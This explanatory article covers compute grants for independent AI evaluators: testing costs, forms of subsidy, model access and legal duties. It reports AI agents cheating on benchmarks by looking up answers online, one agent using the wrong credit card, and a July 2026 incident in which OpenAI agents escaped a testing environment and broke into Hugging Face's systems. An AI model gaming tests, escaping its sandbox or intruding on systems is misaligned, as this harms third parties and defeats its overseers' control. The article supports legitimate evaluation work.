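# Compute Grants for Independent AI Evaluators in Universities and Firms

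## AI assessment, computing power and the kinds of grant

A compute grant is a subsidy for computing power. It can be time on a shared machine, credit with a cloud company or an AI company, or money that the recipient must spend on computing. Governments, donors and AI companies have begun to give such grants to independent evaluators, meaning people and organisations that assess AI systems they did not build.

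AI assessment covers testing an AI system and checking claims about it. The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. An audit checks a developer's claims about its systems or practices against evidence or a standard. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, for instance by looking for prompts that get a chatbot to produce instructions it should refuse to give.

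All of this takes computing power ("compute"), because the evaluator has to run the model for every question. Answers vary from run to run, so careful evaluators repeat each question, and they often use a second model to grade the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which Singapore's AI safety institute tested two models in ten languages. The exercise needed more than 6,000 translated prompts, an AI model to score the answers and human annotators to check the scores. An agent evaluation, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, takes even more compute because the model runs at every step.

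### Who tests AI systems

Developers do most of the testing themselves. The 2026 mapping *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, and classed 68% as internal. Outside evaluators did the remaining 166 or so, and developers fund some of those evaluators too. But the Frontier Model Forum, which large AI developers set up, says that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that a developer lacks.

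University groups mostly build benchmarks and publish scores. Stanford's HELM, for example, runs many models through the same tests. Academics usually have the same access to models as the public, which limits what they can find out. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that such work is easier to scale than assessments that depend on a company's private information.

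The specialist nonprofits are small. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests mainly for deception, at 15 to 20. They think only a few hundred people, including government staff, work in dedicated safety evaluation of the most capable models. The nonprofits publish research and report on particular models, sometimes after seeing material the developer keeps from the public. METR, for example, reviewed the evidence and methods behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

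For-profit evaluators sell assessments or the tools for making them. Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well a model's safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass those safeguards. Many more companies sell assurance and software to businesses that only use AI. The *AI Governance Vendor Report* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a significant increase in the number of these companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, firms and nonprofits that work with a developer's private information almost always do so under confidential contracts. The public may therefore be unable to read the results of such work even when it is publicly subsidized.

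Government institutes are somewhat different because they draw on state budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Institutes test models, sometimes before release, and write free testing software and guidance for others. For example, NAAIMES, an international network of ten members, produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a manual for third-party evaluators. Institutes can also give grants. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare grants to third parties with having institutes build every test in-house. They expect grants to bring in more test developers and more experimentation but to weaken quality control.

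### GPU-hours and API credits

Which kind of computing an evaluator needs depends on who holds the model.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model on their own or a borrowed machine. The computing this takes is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, so eight processors running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours. Tests that involve training a model also use GPU-hours. People who download a model can retrain it, perhaps to remove its safeguards, and Thurnherr and colleagues point out that anyone designing a misuse test for such a model must be able to retrain it too. Researchers also need GPU-hours to study a model's internals by recording the activity inside the network as it produces an answer.

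The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells answers through an online interface called an API. The evaluator needs API credits, which are prepaid and used up according to the amount of text processed. No public supercomputer can run a closed model, because its operator does not have the parameters.

A grant of the wrong kind can be useless to an evaluator, as two African projects show. For a benchmark called Uhura, Masakhane, an African research community, translated two English question sets into six African languages and tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with free credits from OpenAI. GPU-hours on a national machine could not have produced those scores, because the models were closed. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed GPU time instead. It used about 20 GPU-hours to train and test speech-recognition models and learn how much recorded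 speech they require. Credits for querying another organisation's chatbot would not have helped it do this.

The division is not always strict in practice. Some cloud companies resell closed models, so cloud credit can sometimes buy both kinds of computing. An evaluator with GPU-hours can also use an open-weight model to grade a closed model's answers.

Evaluators who run a model themselves have more control but also more work. NAAIMES warns that self-hosted models are especially prone to run in a degraded state because of software bugs, wrong settings or quantisation (storing the parameters at lower precision to save memory). The average score may not reveal the fault, so it recommends first checking a small sample against published results. Evaluators who use an API avoid most of this work but depend on the provider. Brundage and colleagues list problems including very low rate limits,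 model updates in the middle of a test, and providers switching to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded.

Neither kind of computing lets evaluators look inside a closed model. Access is black-box when evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box when they can examine the parameters and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the model's written reasoning. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that testing through an API alone cannot identify some systemic risks. If so, identifying them requires the developer's permission for deeper access, which no grant-giver can supply. Some developers may give it. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026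 to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges.

### Forms of subsidy

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sorts public compute into general-purpose public supercomputers, public machines specifically for AI, networks of smaller data centres, and market-based schemes in which the state subsidises purchases from commercial providers. These categories are based on who supplies the machines, which is what a ministry has to decide. A different grouping is more useful for evaluators. The differences between the first three categories matter little to them, as long as the machines have suitable chips, because in each case the grant is a number of hours. The typology also covers only government money, so it leaves out the credits that AI companies give away and the cash that foundations provide.

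| Form | Who bears the cost | What the recipient can choose | How easily it goes to other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on a public machine | Taxpayers, who fund the hardware, power and staff even when the machine is idle | The experiment and much of the software, but not the chips or the queue | Hard to turn into money, easy to spend on a different computation |
| Cloud vouchers | A government, or the cloud company if it gives its own credits; the recipient pays any remainder | Chips, timing and software, within the eligible providers | Fairly easily, since almost any computation will run and the recipient may find a buyer |
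| API credits | Usually the AI company; a government or donor if it buys them | Which of that company's models to query, and with what questions | Easily within the organisation, for instance on routine coding or drafting |
| Earmarked cash | A government or donor | Any computing on sale | Most easily, because it can replace money that the recipient had already budgeted |

The value of time on a public machine depends on how well the machine suits the research. Davies and Vipra report that some people now consider the UK's ARCHER2 supercomputer the wrong choice because it has no GPUs and is poorly suited to AI research. Checking how recipients use their hours is also difficult. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved technical problem, since the operator would have to tell one kind of computation from another without intruding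 on researchers' private data.

Vouchers often cover only part of the bill. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) describes city schemes in China that cut computing costs by 40–50%. Paying the rest is hard for a poor university group, but it discourages people from asking for computing they do not need. India lets approved organisations choose their chips or cloud service before they apply for a subsidy, and it forbids resale. The ban makes sense because a voucher that can easily be sold is close to money. Davies and Vipra's main worry about market-based schemes is that the state will end up simply subsidising the incumbent companies.

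When an AI company gives API credits, it bears only the cost of running the model, which is presumably well below the list price. Adan and colleagues read the published terms of the programmes that African evaluators had used. OpenAI and Anthropic tied their credits to particular projects, required a fresh application for more, and did not disclose what rules, if any, they set on publishing results. Evaluators who use the credits also reveal their test questions to the company under test. Brundage and colleagues say that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on such data, and training on it would spoil the test for later models. A government could buy credits and distribute them itself. The company would then no longer choose the evaluators, but it would receive public money for being tested.

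Cash spares evaluators from having to combine support from many sources. The team behind IrokoBench, a test of models in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources and had to apply for each separately. With cash, it could have moved money between GPU-hours and API credits as its plans changed. Adan and colleagues also rate a project on a foundation grant as more independent than projects on company credits. They looked at only twelve projects, and part of that result follows from how they score independence, since they count a grant as under the evaluator's control and credits as something the provider may withdraw. That difference is still real, because a provider can stop the work by withdrawing its credits.

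### What a grant adds

Economists who study subsidies ask what would have happened without them. Additionality is the part of a funded activity that would not have happened without the grant. Crowding out occurs when a grant replaces money that the recipient or another funder would otherwise have spent on the same thing.

Suppose a nonprofit has set aside $100,000 for four evaluations this year, each needing $25,000 of computing (the figures are invented). It then wins a $100,000 compute grant. If it uses the grant to run the same four evaluations and moves its own money into salaries or savings, additionality is zero and crowding out is complete. The funder's paperwork will still look perfect, because the nonprofit spent the whole grant on computing.

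If the nonprofit instead runs six evaluations, its total spending on computing rises from $100,000 to $150,000, so half the grant pays for additional computing and half replaces the nonprofit's own money. The funder has paid $100,000 for two extra evaluations, or $50,000 each, which is twice the computing cost of one evaluation.

A grant can also add nothing without crowding anything out, if the hours go unused. That tends to happen when something other than computing is the binding constraint, the shortage that limits output. Say the nonprofit has one engineer, who can prepare and check four evaluations a year. More GPU-hours would not let it complete a fifth. Crowding out might then do some good, because the $100,000 it frees could hire a second engineer, but a cash grant would have done the same thing more directly.

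Researchers disagree about what most limits evaluators in practice. Brundage and colleagues suspect that the biggest barrier to rigorous work is a lack of time and resources, since evaluators have a fraction of developers' computing budgets and rarely get more than a few weeks for testing. Reuel and colleagues cite one study in which most academic researchers did not see computing power as their main constraint, and others which found that unequal access to it limits academics' role in frontier research.

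People disagree about public compute grants in similar ways. Some think independent evaluators cannot afford the tests they ought to run, so governments should pay for the computing, as Thurnherr and colleagues propose for academics. Others think the real shortages are of access to models, skills and demand for assessments, and that funders should fix those before buying more computing time. Still others think AI companies, customers and donors should pay. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes a common fund that the leading developers would pay into.

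## The case for public grants: independent evaluators cannot afford the tests

Supporters of public compute grants argue that governments should pay for the computing that independent evaluators need. A credible test of an advanced AI system takes a lot of computing, and these evaluators have little of it. Anyone can use a test result once the evaluator publishes it, so no single buyer will pay what it is worth to everyone.

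Most of the evidence is about cost. High cost alone doesn't justify a subsidy, so the case for grants also requires the claim about buyers to be true.

### Why buyers underpay for test results

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. Published test results fit this description fairly well. Suppose a test of an AI model costs $50,000, and 100 companies thinking of using the model would each gain $2,000 from knowing the result (the figures are invented). The result is worth $200,000 to them in total, but no company gains enough to order the test alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it. The companies could split the cost, but they would then have a reason to keep the result from everyone who had not contributed, including regulators and the public.

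Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress* that high benchmarking costs have led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the capital to test many models. They value these firms but note that the firms share only part of what they know and keep other information, such as historical prices, hidden or hard to access. A company that makes its money from test results has to withhold some information so that it can sell it. Artificial Analysis is a partial counterexample, since it publishes scores for many models.

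Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that developers have their own reasons to test, since a company that understands its model's limits can build a more useful one. They doubt that this incentive is enough. Customers and regulators understand AI risks poorly, so they do not reward safe products as much as they might. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall on people who never bought the product. A company that releases first may also gain more than one that delays its release to run safety tests.

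The public-good argument applies only to results that the public can read, so a grant for work done under a confidential contract mostly subsidises a private service. The argument also supports paying evaluators' salaries or buying finished assessments just as much as it supports grants of computing. Justifying computing grants in particular requires showing that evaluators are short of computing.

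### Proposals from 2020 to 2024

The proposal goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and many co-authors on how outsiders could check AI developers' claims. It recommended that governments give academics substantially more funding for computing so that they could verify those claims. Researchers could use the computing to build open alternatives to commercial models, run large models on their own machines and stress-test them, search for failures automatically, and check how much computing a system had really needed.

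The group also considered companies' own support programmes, but thought these would grow or shrink with each company's finances. They admitted that public provision might cost a lot, which governments should weigh against other uses of the money.

One of their remarks is out of date, because agent evaluations have made black-box tests some of the most expensive of all. They thought black-box testing needed little computing because a tester could query the model remotely, and they wanted the extra computing mainly for work on local copies. That was reasonable when a test meant sending a model some questions.

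Later in 2020, Ahmed and Wahed named the underlying complaint the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had increased their participation since deep learning took off in 2012. They attributed the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities to computing power.

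Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable machine-learning models, focusing on the quarter that used the most computing for their time. The share of these built by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. They recommended public computing for research that industry is likely to neglect, starting with the scrutiny and interpretation of large models. But their figures only cover who builds large models. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one of the same size, so an academic lab that no longer trains large models may still be able to test them.

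The proposal reached the US government in March 2024, in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had asked for views on AI accountability and received more than 1,440 comments. The report drew on these comments to make eight recommendations for the agency. One was for federal agencies to invest in what independent evaluation requires, including "computing and cloud infrastructure". Goodman wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. The report also endorsed more computing for "researchers and businesses", so it did not limit public support to universities.

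NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) lists computing alongside access to systems, education, research, prizes, datasets and government hiring, without ranking them. One commenter cited by Goodman named five things that drive the cost of an audit: computing, technical expertise, legal expertise, knowledge of the social setting, and the creation of test data.

Goodman's recommendation does not appear to have led to a federal computing programme specifically for auditors or red-teamers. The NAIRR was already running as a pilot under President Biden's executive order on AI. Congress ended its session in January 2025 without passing the bill that would have made the NAIRR permanent, and President Trump revoked the order the same month. The AI Safety Institute survived, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June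 2025.

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued in *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that the United States should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, and not "divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". Omaar thought voluntary frameworks would deal with risks better. Figures on the cost of testing can't answer this objection, because Omaar questions whether more assessment is worth having at all.

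### What a test costs

The best-documented testing costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They ran 21,730 attempts at individual tasks and spent about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt.

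In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, compared this figure with the cost of other tests. Its analysis, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026), converts GPU time into dollars at $2.50 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and $1.50 for the less powerful A10.

| Test | What one evaluation involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model answers questions in 42 settings | $85 to $10,926 in API fees |
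| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent tries to fix 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent answers questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| The Well | Researchers train one new model design on 16 scientific datasets | About $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
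| HAL | Nine models take nine agent benchmarks | About $40,000 |

The ranges are wide because the cost depends on the model and on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In HAL, a million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Running PaperBench means paying for the agent's model, the grading model and GPU time. The agent's use of OpenAI's o1 model costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all twenty. Grading with a cheaper model adds $66 per paper, or $1,320. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600, which is more than the attempts themselves. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI also made a version that leaves out running the code and costs about $4,200.

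These prices are for models that developers have since replaced. The newest in HAL were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and PaperBench's figure is for an even older model. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, who has studied AI prices for the research group Epoch AI, expects thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities to cost perhaps "on the order of millions of dollars per year".

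Whether evaluators can afford this depends a lot on who they are. According to the Hugging Face article, one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, so a doctoral student or small university group probably cannot afford $9,500 for one PaperBench result without a grant. For a nonprofit with a few dozen technical staff, that amount is a small fraction of one engineer's salary. The cost would become a burden only if the nonprofit ran many such tests, or much longer ones.

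Some of the expense is also avoidable. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. Evaluators cannot always tell in advance which setups will be wasteful, but they would have much less reason to find out if a funder paid every bill.

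Most of these bills are for API use. A grant of GPU-hours could cover The Well but not the $8,000 needed to query a closed model for PaperBench, so the high price of agent evaluations is mainly a reason to grant API credits or cash.

### Repeat runs

Each agent price above covers a single run, but an agent's performance varies between runs. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, for example, the success rate falls from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs, according to the Hugging Face article.

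If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would pass all eight runs only 1.7% of the time (0.6^8 ≈ 0.017). If it always succeeded on the same 60% of tasks and always failed on the rest, the figure would stay at 60%. The actual figure is 25%, so the agent is dependable on some tasks and succeeds only some of the time on others. Evaluators need more than one run of each task to tell which are which, and someone deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds would want to know.

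Repeats multiply the cost directly:

- Eight runs of everything in HAL would cost 8 × $40,000 = $320,000.
- Eight PaperBench runs of one agent would cost 8 × $9,500 = $76,000.
- Three PaperBench runs of each of six models, about what a researcher would need for a publishable comparison, would cost 3 × 6 × $9,500 = $171,000.

The $320,000 is a little misleading as a measure of what an evaluator needs, because few evaluators want to test all nine models on all nine benchmarks. One run of a single model on a single benchmark costs about $490 on average across HAL's 81 combinations, so eight runs of a typical combination would cost around $4,000.

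Repeats are also not always the best way to spend money. Eight runs cut the error from an agent's inconsistency by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight, but they do not reduce the error from having few tasks. With only 50 tasks, an agent that can solve half of all such problems will often score 7 percentage points too high or too low because of which tasks the benchmark's makers chose. An evaluator who wants an accurate average may therefore do better to add tasks, but measuring an agent's reliability requires repeated runs.

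### Longer attempts

An evaluator also has to decide how long to let an agent work. The usual limit is a token budget, which counts both what the model reads and what it writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that tight budgets can make agents look much less capable than they are.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI summarises the effect as a time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the same models were given 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. On a longer exercise, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert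 roughly 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens.

Fixed budgets have this effect because longer tasks use more tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks from METR, the tokens an agent needed rose with human completion time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so an evaluator who keeps last year's budget may understate this year's progress.

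AISI ran 71 of these narrow tasks five times per model. Those runs would use at most 0.9 billion tokens at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and at most 17.8 billion at 50 million per attempt. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, the maximum bill for one model rises from about $900 to about $17,800. The real increase would be less than twentyfold, because an attempt stops when the agent succeeds.

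AISI's full results are more mixed than the cybersecurity figures alone. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five public benchmarks and compared their scores with those they achieved within the budgets normally allowed in published evaluations. The extra tokens added about 12 percentage points each on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. They added 1.3 points on TerminalBench and only 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, both of which test software work. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, hardly changed.

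The software results look inconsistent with AISI's summary, which reports a gain of around 25% on those two tests, because the starting points differ. The summary measures gains from 1 million tokens, but published evaluations of these tests already allow up to about 7 million and 16 million, and by then the models have made most of their gains.

Some of the gains also depend on the testing conditions. In half of the attempts, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking or programming, where an agent can see whether its code works, but much less so for medical advice. On three of the five benchmarks, more than nine in ten failed attempts ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, so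 a larger budget would have helped little. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

Evaluators need large budgets most for long tasks in which the agent can check its own work. These include cyberattacks, where it is dangerous to conclude wrongly that a model is incapable. If a small nonprofit stops its test at 2.5 million tokens and reports that a model cannot carry out an attack, a well-funded attacker may find that it can. The nonprofit could accurately report its score as a lower bound, but that is little use to someone who has to decide whether a model is safe to release. This is probably the best argument for subsidising evaluators' computing. AISI is trying to reduce the expense by working out the smallest budget that gives an informative answer, and by predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones.

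### Whether tests will get cheaper

Computing keeps getting cheaper, so one might expect the problem to solve itself. Gundlach and colleagues used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to test this. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year on tests of science questions and mathematics. (Their estimate for software tasks was similar, but with so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall at all.)

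Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because better models are larger and write much longer reasoning. As Gundlach and colleagues explain, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the total cost still rises tenfold. The 3-to-18 range comes from a handful of record-setting models, so it should not be taken as a forecast. Across all the models in the researchers' data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

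Studying last year's abilities therefore gets cheaper every year, but testing new models when they come out does not. This early testing is more urgent, because the same falling prices soon put new capabilities, including dangerous ones, within reach of many more people.

A better objection is that evaluators could learn the same things from smaller tests. For benchmarks made of fixed questions, this is largely true. The Hugging Face article describes research on HELM that cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Other researchers cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. They could do so because most questions add little. A question that nearly every model gets right, or nearly every model gets wrong, does not help tell models apart. Researchers can use past results to estimate how difficult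 each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then keep only the most informative questions.

At those rates, the original HELM study, which cost roughly $100,000 across 30 models, would cost $1,000 or less. Groups that run this kind of benchmark, including many at universities, hardly need a public programme to pay for it.

Agent evaluations can be shrunk much less. The best method in the same article keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, and it cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks often have only a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, so fewer can be dropped, and each remaining task is still a long and expensive run. Results also vary between runs and between scaffolds, and dropping tasks leaves less data to average over. The method would reduce the cost of eight HAL runs from $320,000 to between $91,000 and $160,000.

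There is no general way to shrink a test that involves training models. To evaluate one new design on The Well, researchers train it on 16 datasets with five different settings each, at 12 hours per run, for a total of 960 GPU-hours. They are measuring the trained model, so they cannot skip the training. They can only use fewer datasets or stop sooner, which makes their findings narrower.

These reductions also suit leaderboards better than safety evaluations. They preserve the ranking of models, but a safety evaluator usually wants to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous task at all. The filter for agent benchmarks removes tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier agents solved, which are the tasks where a new capability would first appear. The filter also requires earlier results, so somebody must pay for the full test before anyone can run the short one.

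### Sharing the results that already exist

Evaluators often pay for runs that someone else has already done. The Hugging Face article describes a developer that pays for a set of agent tests, an academic group that pays again to reproduce part of it, an auditor that pays a third time and a journalist who pays a fourth. They repeat the work because the earlier testers usually published only a score, without the exact settings or a record of what the model did on each task. The EvalEval Coalition has built a common format for such records, called Every Eval Ever, and a public collection of them.

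Kapoor and colleagues published the full logs of all their runs, about 2.5 billion tokens, and used a language model to search some of them. They found problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some had used the wrong credit card to book a flight. One scaffold had also leaked test data to the agents, which invalidated results the researchers had already paid a significant amount for. Anyone can now study the same behaviour without paying for the runs again.

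Sharing test results could save a lot of money, but the savings are easy to overstate. If two groups use each set of runs instead of one, the cost per user halves. Four groups that shared the $40,000 HAL data instead of each buying their own would save $120,000 in total. The coalition suggests that having even two groups use each set of expensive test results would save more than every method of shrinking tests combined. This seems inconsistent with its own figures, because the shrinking method for agent benchmarks already saves at least as much per run as a second user would.

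Logs cannot help with a model that nobody has tested yet, and new models account for much of the demand. They are also a poor substitute for new tests when checking a developer's own results, because the developer produced the logs and an independent check requires rerunning at least some of the tests. Publishing everything also raises the risk that developers will train later models on the test. An evaluator can reduce that risk by keeping some tasks private, but other evaluators then have to pay to run those tasks themselves.

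## The case for fixing model access, skills and demand first

Testing is expensive, but paying for evaluators' computing may not lead them to do more or better work. An evaluator with plenty of computing credits can still lack permission to examine the right model, staff who can design the test, or a client who wants the result. Some people think these shortages, not a lack of computing, limit what evaluators can do.

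### Four barriers in the British market

The best official evidence for this view is the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). "AI assurance" is the British term for the business of assessing AI systems. The roadmap draws on roundtables with assurance firms, regulators and other companies. It lists four barriers to a better market, none of which is computing: quality, skills, information access and innovation.

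Buyers find it hard to judge the quality of an assessment because technical standards are still developing and no nationally accredited organisation issues certificates in the field. Assurance firms struggle to hire people who understand machine learning, law and AI standards, and nobody has settled which mix of these skills the job requires. Companies under assessment may refuse to share data or models, either to protect trade secrets or because they have other priorities. Some fear handing over too much because they don't know what an assessor needs. Assurance firms, developers and researchers also lack places to work out new testing methods together, which holds back innovation.

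The government's remedies follow from this list. It plans a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills an assessor needs and work out what information each type of assessment requires. Apart from a small innovation fund, none of the remedies pays for testing.

The four barriers are good evidence about ordinary assurance firms, but the absence of computing from the list is weak evidence about the handful of organisations that test the most capable models. The market consists of 524 companies with about 12,500 employees, and typical services such as bias audits and risk assessments need little computing. Few of these firms would ever run an agent for 50 million tokens. The government also published a separate Compute Roadmap that year, so officials may have regarded computing as someone else's responsibility.

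### Testing by permission

Organisations that test the most capable models have a more basic problem because developers do not have to give them access. Some testers interviewed in July 2026 for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* were getting days with a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get. Researchers often share a single API connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap.

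Compute credits don't raise a developer's cap on usage. Suppose a developer limits an evaluator to 1 million tokens a minute and allows five days for testing (the figures are invented). The evaluator can use at most 7.2 billion tokens, but the cybersecurity tests that AISI ran could use up to 17.8 billion for one model at the largest budget. At $1 per million tokens, a grant that covered all 17.8 billion would have more than $10,000 left when the five days ended.

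Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He considers short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all "downstream of this problem". This is plausible for testing windows and access, since a company that can end an arrangement can also set its terms. It is less obvious for benchmarks, because a legal right to test a model would not make a long agent run cheaper, although it might change who pays for it. Chan is also only one former evaluator, and Axios lists soaring computing costs as a separate pressure on testers.

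Some of the cost of a benchmark is unrelated to computing, so cloud vouchers can't cover it. Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Information about a single flaw would cost more than the entire $40,000 HAL study.

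Companies can also control what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI shared a lot with it, including the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

A more serious case followed a security breach in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Its three researchers worked under limits that more compute would not have removed. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

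### What a legal duty would do for demand

The breach did not trigger a mandatory report. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk.

A law that required developers to have their models assessed would put evaluators in a much stronger position. At the moment, a developer lets evaluators in when it expects to gain from doing so, for instance through useful feedback or reassured customers. It can turn them away when it expects bad news. If it could not release a model without an assessment, evaluators could insist on enough time and access. (This assumes that few evaluators are qualified. If there were many, the developer could go to a less demanding one.)

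The duty would also create paying customers, because developers would have to order the kind of test that no single company would pay for in the earlier example. The price of the test could include the computing. Evaluators who can count on such orders can hire and train people before the work arrives, which a grant of machine time doesn't help them do.

The assessments might still be poor. A company that needs a report and fears its contents has an incentive to choose the cheapest and most lenient evaluator. Lawmakers would have to decide who is qualified to evaluate, what evaluators may see and what they must publish. The UK government says that standards are still developing, so it may be too early to write good rules. If the duty began before evaluators had hired enough people, it could mainly produce quick, shallow reports. This is a reason to work on skills before demand, or at least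 at the same time.

Some laws already require audits or related assessments. Goyal and colleagues point to recent examples in New York City, for automated hiring tools, in California, for children's use of companion chatbots, and in the European Union. For developers of the most capable models, the US Congress has only a proposal so far, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026.

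Requiring developers to have their models assessed would help university groups less than it would help firms. University groups mostly publish benchmarks that no developer has commissioned, so the requirement would not bring them customers. A law could give them a right of access to models, but somebody would still have to pay for their queries.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the past few months, AI companies have given some evaluators much deeper access without such a law. In a trial run in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The newer arrangements place evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, inside the company.

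Anthropic announced the most generous of these in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

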